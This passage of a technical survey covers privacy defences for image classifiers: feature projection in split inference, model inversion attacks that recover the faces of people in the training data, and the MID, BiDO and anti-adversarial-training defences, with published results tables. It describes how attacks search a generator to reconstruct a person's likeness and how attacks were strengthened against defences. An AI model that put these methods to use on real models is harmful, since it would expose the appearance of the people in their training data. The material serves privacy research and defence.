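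### Removing information by construction

Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026), in *LightSplit*, rely on a fixed operation to discard information, so the removal does not depend on how well a penalty trains. Before training, they draw a random matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, and the device then sends

$$\tilde z=R^{\top}z .$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this projection can reduce 4,096 features to 128. It removes any part of $z$ perpendicular to all the columns of $R$, and by the data-processing inequality, $\tilde z$ contains no more information about the image than $z$. Another loss term pulls representations of the same class together. Cihangiroglu and colleagues report up to a sevenfold reduction in what leading attacks could reconstruct, and messages up to 32 times smaller with 97.3% of the original accuracy.

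The projection would barely change the distance correlation. A random projection to 128 dimensions preserves the relative distances between representations to within about 6% for a typical pair, and distance correlation depends only on those distances. The score can therefore stay almost the same when the device discards most of the directions in $z$. It can also fall without the attacker losing anything.

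However, discarding directions does not always discard information. Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the number of features does not guarantee privacy by itself, and that an attacker with a good generative model may need only a few measurements. Suppose a projection combines the label $Y$ and the faint copy of the pixel, $0.01X$, into the single number $0.8Y+0.006X$, and the attacker sees 0.812. Only $Y=1$ gives a value near 0.8, and the remaining 0.012 means that $X=2$. The attacker recovers both the label and the pixel unless the device adds enough noise to hide the last digits.

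## Penalties against the recovery of training data

Engineers have also used dependence penalties to protect the people whose photographs trained a model. These people send nothing to the server when someone uses the finished model, so there is no $z$ of theirs to intercept. In the standard attack, which Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, set out formally, the attacker has the classifier's weights and public images of a similar kind, but none of the private ones. A generator $G$, trained on the public images, turns a vector $w$ into a realistic picture. To find out what person $y$ looks like, the attacker searches for

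$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}\big(f(G(w)),y\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w),$$

where the first term is small when the classifier $f$ is confident that the picture shows $y$, and the second keeps the picture realistic. The result is $G(w^*)$, a likeness of the person rather than a copy of any one photograph.

### Why the reasoning changes

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, argued that these attacks exploit the correlation between a model's inputs and outputs, so an attacker would have less to exploit if the output carried less information about the input. The argument resembles the one for split inference, but it is weaker here. In split inference, $I(X;Z)$ limits what anyone can learn about an image from its own representation. An attacker who has only the model learns from its weights,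 and $I(X;Z)$ does not measure how much can be learned from them.

A face classifier that outputs only a name can still reveal what the people in its training data look like. If it distinguishes 530 equally common people, each output carries about 9 bits, the least the task allows. But if it outputs "Ann" only for faces that look like Ann, anyone with the weights can search for an image that produces that output and obtain her likeness. A bound on what this attacker can recover would have to limit the information that the weights contain about the training images, as Bourne and Allison's bound does.

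Wang and colleagues aimed to hide the whole distribution of images that the model associates with Ann's name, because a good likeness harms her whether or not it matches a photograph in the training set. They used the same point to explain why differential privacy had done poorly against these attacks. It limits the influence of any single training example, but Ann's face is in all her photographs. Their theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the permitted influence of each example is far below $1/n$ for $n$ examples, which would require too much noise for the model to learn anything. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful at practical noise levels, but a model trained with less noise could still resist particular attacks.

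### MID

The defence that Wang and colleagues proposed is MID, which did well on prompts and poorly on images in the feature-inversion tests. Its original loss penalises the information that the prediction $\hat Y$ carries about the input:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f(X),Y)\big]+\lambda\,I(X;\hat Y).$$

For neural networks, the method inserts a noisy layer $Z$ before the output. By the data-processing inequality, $I(X;\hat Y)\le I(X;Z)$, so the method penalises $I(X;Z)$ instead of $I(X;\hat Y)$, using the fixed-prior bound. The resulting loss is the information bottleneck objective.

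Wang and colleagues tested MID on faces from CelebA against an early generative attack. A network trained with MID reached 80.8% accuracy, and one trained with differential privacy reached 81.4%. Faces recovered from the differentially private network kept many of the target's features, while those recovered from the MID network looked almost completely different from the target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MID does not prevent the attack and only offers a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

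### BiDO

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) objected in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* that MID's penalty works against the task, because a classifier is useful only if its predictions depend on its inputs. They demonstrated this by penalising a kernel measure of dependence between inputs and predictions. When they raised the penalty weight from 5 to 20, a face classifier's accuracy fell from about 85% to 0.15%. The result supports their general objection, but it does not show at what point MID itself would fail, because MID uses a different measure.

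Their alternative, BiDO, penalises dependence between the input and several intermediate layers $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$, and rewards dependence between those layers and the label:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\lambda_x\,d(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\,d(Y,Z_j)\big].$$

The measure $d$ is either HSIC, a kernel-based measure related to distance covariance, or constrained covariance (COCO). COCO is the largest covariance between any function of one variable and any function of the other, with set limits on both functions.

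Peng and colleagues measured how often the recovered faces were identified correctly, which they call attack accuracy. On CelebA, KED-MI, a strong attack at the time, reached 75.9% against an undefended network, 69.6% against MID, and 46.5% against BiDO with HSIC. The BiDO network's own accuracy was 80.4%, slightly higher than the MID network's 78.7% but lower than the undefended network's 86.2%.

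It is less clear that the penalty on the input produced this protection. Peng and colleagues also trained networks with each term alone:

| Terms added to the task loss | Accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSIC, input penalty only | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| HSIC, label reward only | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| HSIC, both | 76.4% | 31.4% |
| COCO, input penalty only | 85.0% | 63.4% |
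| COCO, label reward only | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| COCO, both | 74.5% | 48.7% |

With HSIC, the label reward alone cut attack accuracy by more than half. Adding the input penalty made the network 12 points more accurate and slightly easier to attack. With COCO, the input penalty had no effect by itself, but it lowered attack accuracy by 10 points when combined with the label reward. So only the COCO results somewhat support the idea that reducing dependence on the input protects the training data.

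### Low HSIC without protection

Torp, Smith and Breuer tested that idea directly in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026). They trained ResNet-152 on FaceScrub with several defences, measured HSIC between the images and the output of each of the network's four main blocks, and attacked each network with PPA, which searches a high-quality face generator trained on photographs of other people. TL-DMI, another defence in the table, starts from a public network and trains only its later layers on the private images.

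| Defence | Accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| BiDO, usual weights | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, low-HSIC variant | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

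MID more than halved attack accuracy while lowering classification accuracy by less than one point, and HSIC fell only in the last block. BiDO with its usual weights did not lower HSIC, although HSIC is part of its loss. Torp and colleagues then removed BiDO's label reward and reduced the input penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.001. HSIC collapsed in the first three blocks, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time. That figure is less precise because they attacked only 75 of the 530 people in that variant, but a large benefit would very likely still have shown. The attack succeeded 81.7% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained in the same way.

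A defender therefore can't treat a low HSIC score as evidence that the training data is safe. The table provides less evidence about whether lower dependence would help. MID's noisy layer comes after all four blocks, so the HSIC scores don't cover the layer that MID penalises. BiDO's almost identical scores in four very different layers also suggest that the estimate was close to its maximum, where it would barely change with dependence.

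The low-HSIC variant has a similar problem. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone, so the fourth block's output cannot contain more information about the image than the third's. Yet the HSIC score rises from 9.3 in the third block to 71.8 in the fourth. The third block's output must still have contained the information that produced the fourth block's high score, in a form that the HSIC kernel was barely sensitive to. This could happen if the features shrank while the kernel's width stayed fixed. The variant lowered the HSIC score in three blocks but may have removed little information.

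### Scrambled labels and deleted pixels

Torp and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that each "person" in the training set was a random collection of faces. ResNet-152 memorised 99.6% of these labels but classified new images no better than chance. The attack failed on this network. Measured in the features of a face recogniser, its best pictures were at a distance of 1.25 from the nearest training photograph of the attacked class, compared with 0.77 for the network trained on correct labels.

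They conclude that memorisation does not cause the leak, but the experiment shows only that a network can memorise its training labels without exposing faces to this attack. The attack recovers the common appearance of a class, and a random collection of faces has none. Memorising a label also takes far less information than memorising a picture, about 9 bits for a random choice among 530 labels. A different attack might still extract individual photographs from a network that had memorised them.

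At the opposite extreme, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph, keeping the same positions each time. A network trained on the remaining pixels reached 91.0% accuracy, and the attack recovered the right person 59.2% of the time. When they instead stopped training an undefended network early, at 91.7% accuracy, the attack succeeded 63.4% of the time. Deleting the pixels therefore gave almost no more protection than stopping training early at a similar accuracy.

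The deletion removed a much smaller share of the information than of the pixels. The photographs were 224 pixels a side, so about 1,100 pixels remained, slightly more than in a whole CIFAR-10 picture. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the network's accuracy shows that the remaining ones were enough to identify people. The generator filled in the rest using general patterns it had learned from faces.

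The result is more damaging to guarantees that cover only unbiased attacks, as those of dFIL and FSInfo also do. Torp and colleagues point out that such a guarantee counts the deleted pixels as perfectly protected, because no unbiased attack could recover values that never affected the network. The guarantee is correct, since the attack did not recover the deleted pixels of any particular photograph, but it does not cover what the people looked like, which the attack did recover.

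### Leakage and adversarial robustness

Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Classifiers are vulnerable to them partly because they rely on "non-robust" features, faint patterns that help to predict the class but mean nothing to people. If a network recognises Ann by the shape of her face, an attacker's search for an image that the network classifies as Ann will move towards that shape. If the network relies on faint patterns instead, the search can find an image that it classifies as Ann but that has no recognisable face.

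The geometric study that formalised the attack suggests why. The generator can only move along directions that change one realistic face into another, so the search uses only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along those directions. In ordinary networks, most of the gradient is useless to the attacker, and networks trained to align their gradients more closely with those directions were easier to attack.

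To test their explanation, Torp and colleagues took 18 networks that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. They measured each network's accuracy $A_\epsilon$ on images in which an adversary could change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, and fitted

$$\text{attack accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1A_{\text{clean}}+\beta_2A_{0.0025}+\beta_3A_{0.0005}+\beta_4A_{0.00001}.$$

The equation explained about 93% of the variation between networks, and accuracy on unaltered images explained almost nothing more once robustness was included. Networks whose defences reduced leakage more tended to be more vulnerable to tiny changes. However, an equation with five coefficients can fit 18 networks closely without describing a general law. In this linear version, the confidence interval for $\beta_3$ also includes zero.

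In practice, this vulnerability harms a defender less than the term "vulnerable" implies. One grey level in an ordinary image file is about 0.0039 on this scale, so all three values of $\epsilon$ are smaller than the smallest change such a file can store. At $\epsilon=0.031$, about eight grey levels, an adversary could fool nearly every network, defended or not. The three smaller values are more useful for measuring which features a network relies on.

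### Anti-adversarial training

A correlation could have other causes, so Torp and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment. They reversed the usual way of making a network robust, which is to train it to ignore adversarial changes. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y'),\qquad y'\ne y,$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights. For each image of a person $y$, they pick another person $y'$ at random and find the tiny change $\delta$ that best makes the current network see $y'$. They then train the network to answer $y'$ for the changed image, which teaches it to rely on the faint pattern and disregard the visible face. The ordinary loss keeps it accurate on unaltered photographs.

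Ten ResNet-152 networks were trained on FaceScrub, five of them randomly assigned to receive the extra term. Attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. The network in the main results classified 93.9% of faces correctly, close to MID's 95.0%, and had an attack accuracy of 5.8%. Its classification accuracy fell to 11.9% when an adversary could change pixel values by at most 0.00001.

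Random assignment is good evidence that the extra term caused the drop in attack accuracy, and the collapse in robustness suggests that it worked through non-robust features. The evidence that MID and BiDO work in the same way is still only the correlation. The experiment also does not rule out a role for dependence, which it was not designed to vary. The title's claim that reducing dependence "does not cause" privacy is therefore too strong. The results support the narrower claim that lowering HSIC, as BiDO estimates it, is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop these attacks.

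None of this carries over directly to split inference, because Torp and colleagues did not test feature inversion. An attacker who must follow the classifier's gradients to find a recognisable face fails when the patterns are faint, but a decoder attack on a customer's $z$ can learn to read faint patterns as well as visible ones. Anti-adversarial training might therefore leave $z$ as revealing as before. It also doesn't affect the information bounds for noisy representations, which concern what one message reveals about one image.

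### Stronger attacks on the same defences

In October 2026 the same three researchers, Smith, Torp and Breuer, reported in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the standard attack had understated the leaks. They made two simple changes to PPA, replacing its loss with cross-entropy, or with a variant whose gradient does not fade as the classifier grows confident, and making the search's initial steps ten times larger. The table compares the standard attack with the most successful of the three versions, on ResNet-152. NegLS makes the classifier overconfident to weaken the attacker's gradients, and Trap-MID plants a false shortcut to mislead the search.

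| Defence | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

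On FaceScrub, MID still reduced leakage, from 96.9% for the undefended network to 59.0%. On CelebA, the MID network leaked more than the undefended one, although it was also less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%). BiDO reduced leakage on both datasets, but on CelebA it lowered classification accuracy by almost ten points, which would itself reduce leakage somewhat.

Smith and colleagues also applied the changes to IF-GMI, which searches the generator's internal layers, but its success against MID on FaceScrub fell from 38.0% to below 30%. Unmodified IF-GMI recovered 97.6% of faces from the undefended network, so MID's benefit on this dataset is not limited to one attack. But the changes were generic, and an attacker who designed a search around MID's noisy layer might do better.

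The leakage figures depend partly on the classifier that judges the recovered faces. Smith and colleagues rescored the same pictures with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For the standard attack on FaceScrub, the undefended network's leakage fell from 82.3% to 46.3%, while leakage from the more strongly adversarially trained of two networks rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. The new classifier may recognise visible facial structure that the old one missed, or it may be biased towards networks trained in the same way as itself. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier's scores as the truth, and human judges would help settle the question. On CelebA, under the strongest attack and with the new classifier, MID still leaked more than the undefended network, at 70.2% against 66.2%.

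The stronger attacks also extended the link between robustness and leakage to more networks. Smith and colleagues applied the July equation, adapted for percentages, to 32 networks with other defences or training methods, but it predicted leakage poorly. They then refitted it on 16 networks that were undefended or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested it on the same 32. Its typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and judge, and 16 with the strongest attack and the new judge.

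This is better evidence for a general relationship than the July fit, because the test networks played no part in the fitting. The individual coefficients are much less reliable. The coefficient for accuracy under the smallest changes was positive in July, meaning that higher accuracy went with more leakage, but it was negative in all four October fits. With an error of 16 points, a network with a predicted leakage of 40% could easily leak 25% or 55%, so an engineer could not use robustness in place of an actual attack.
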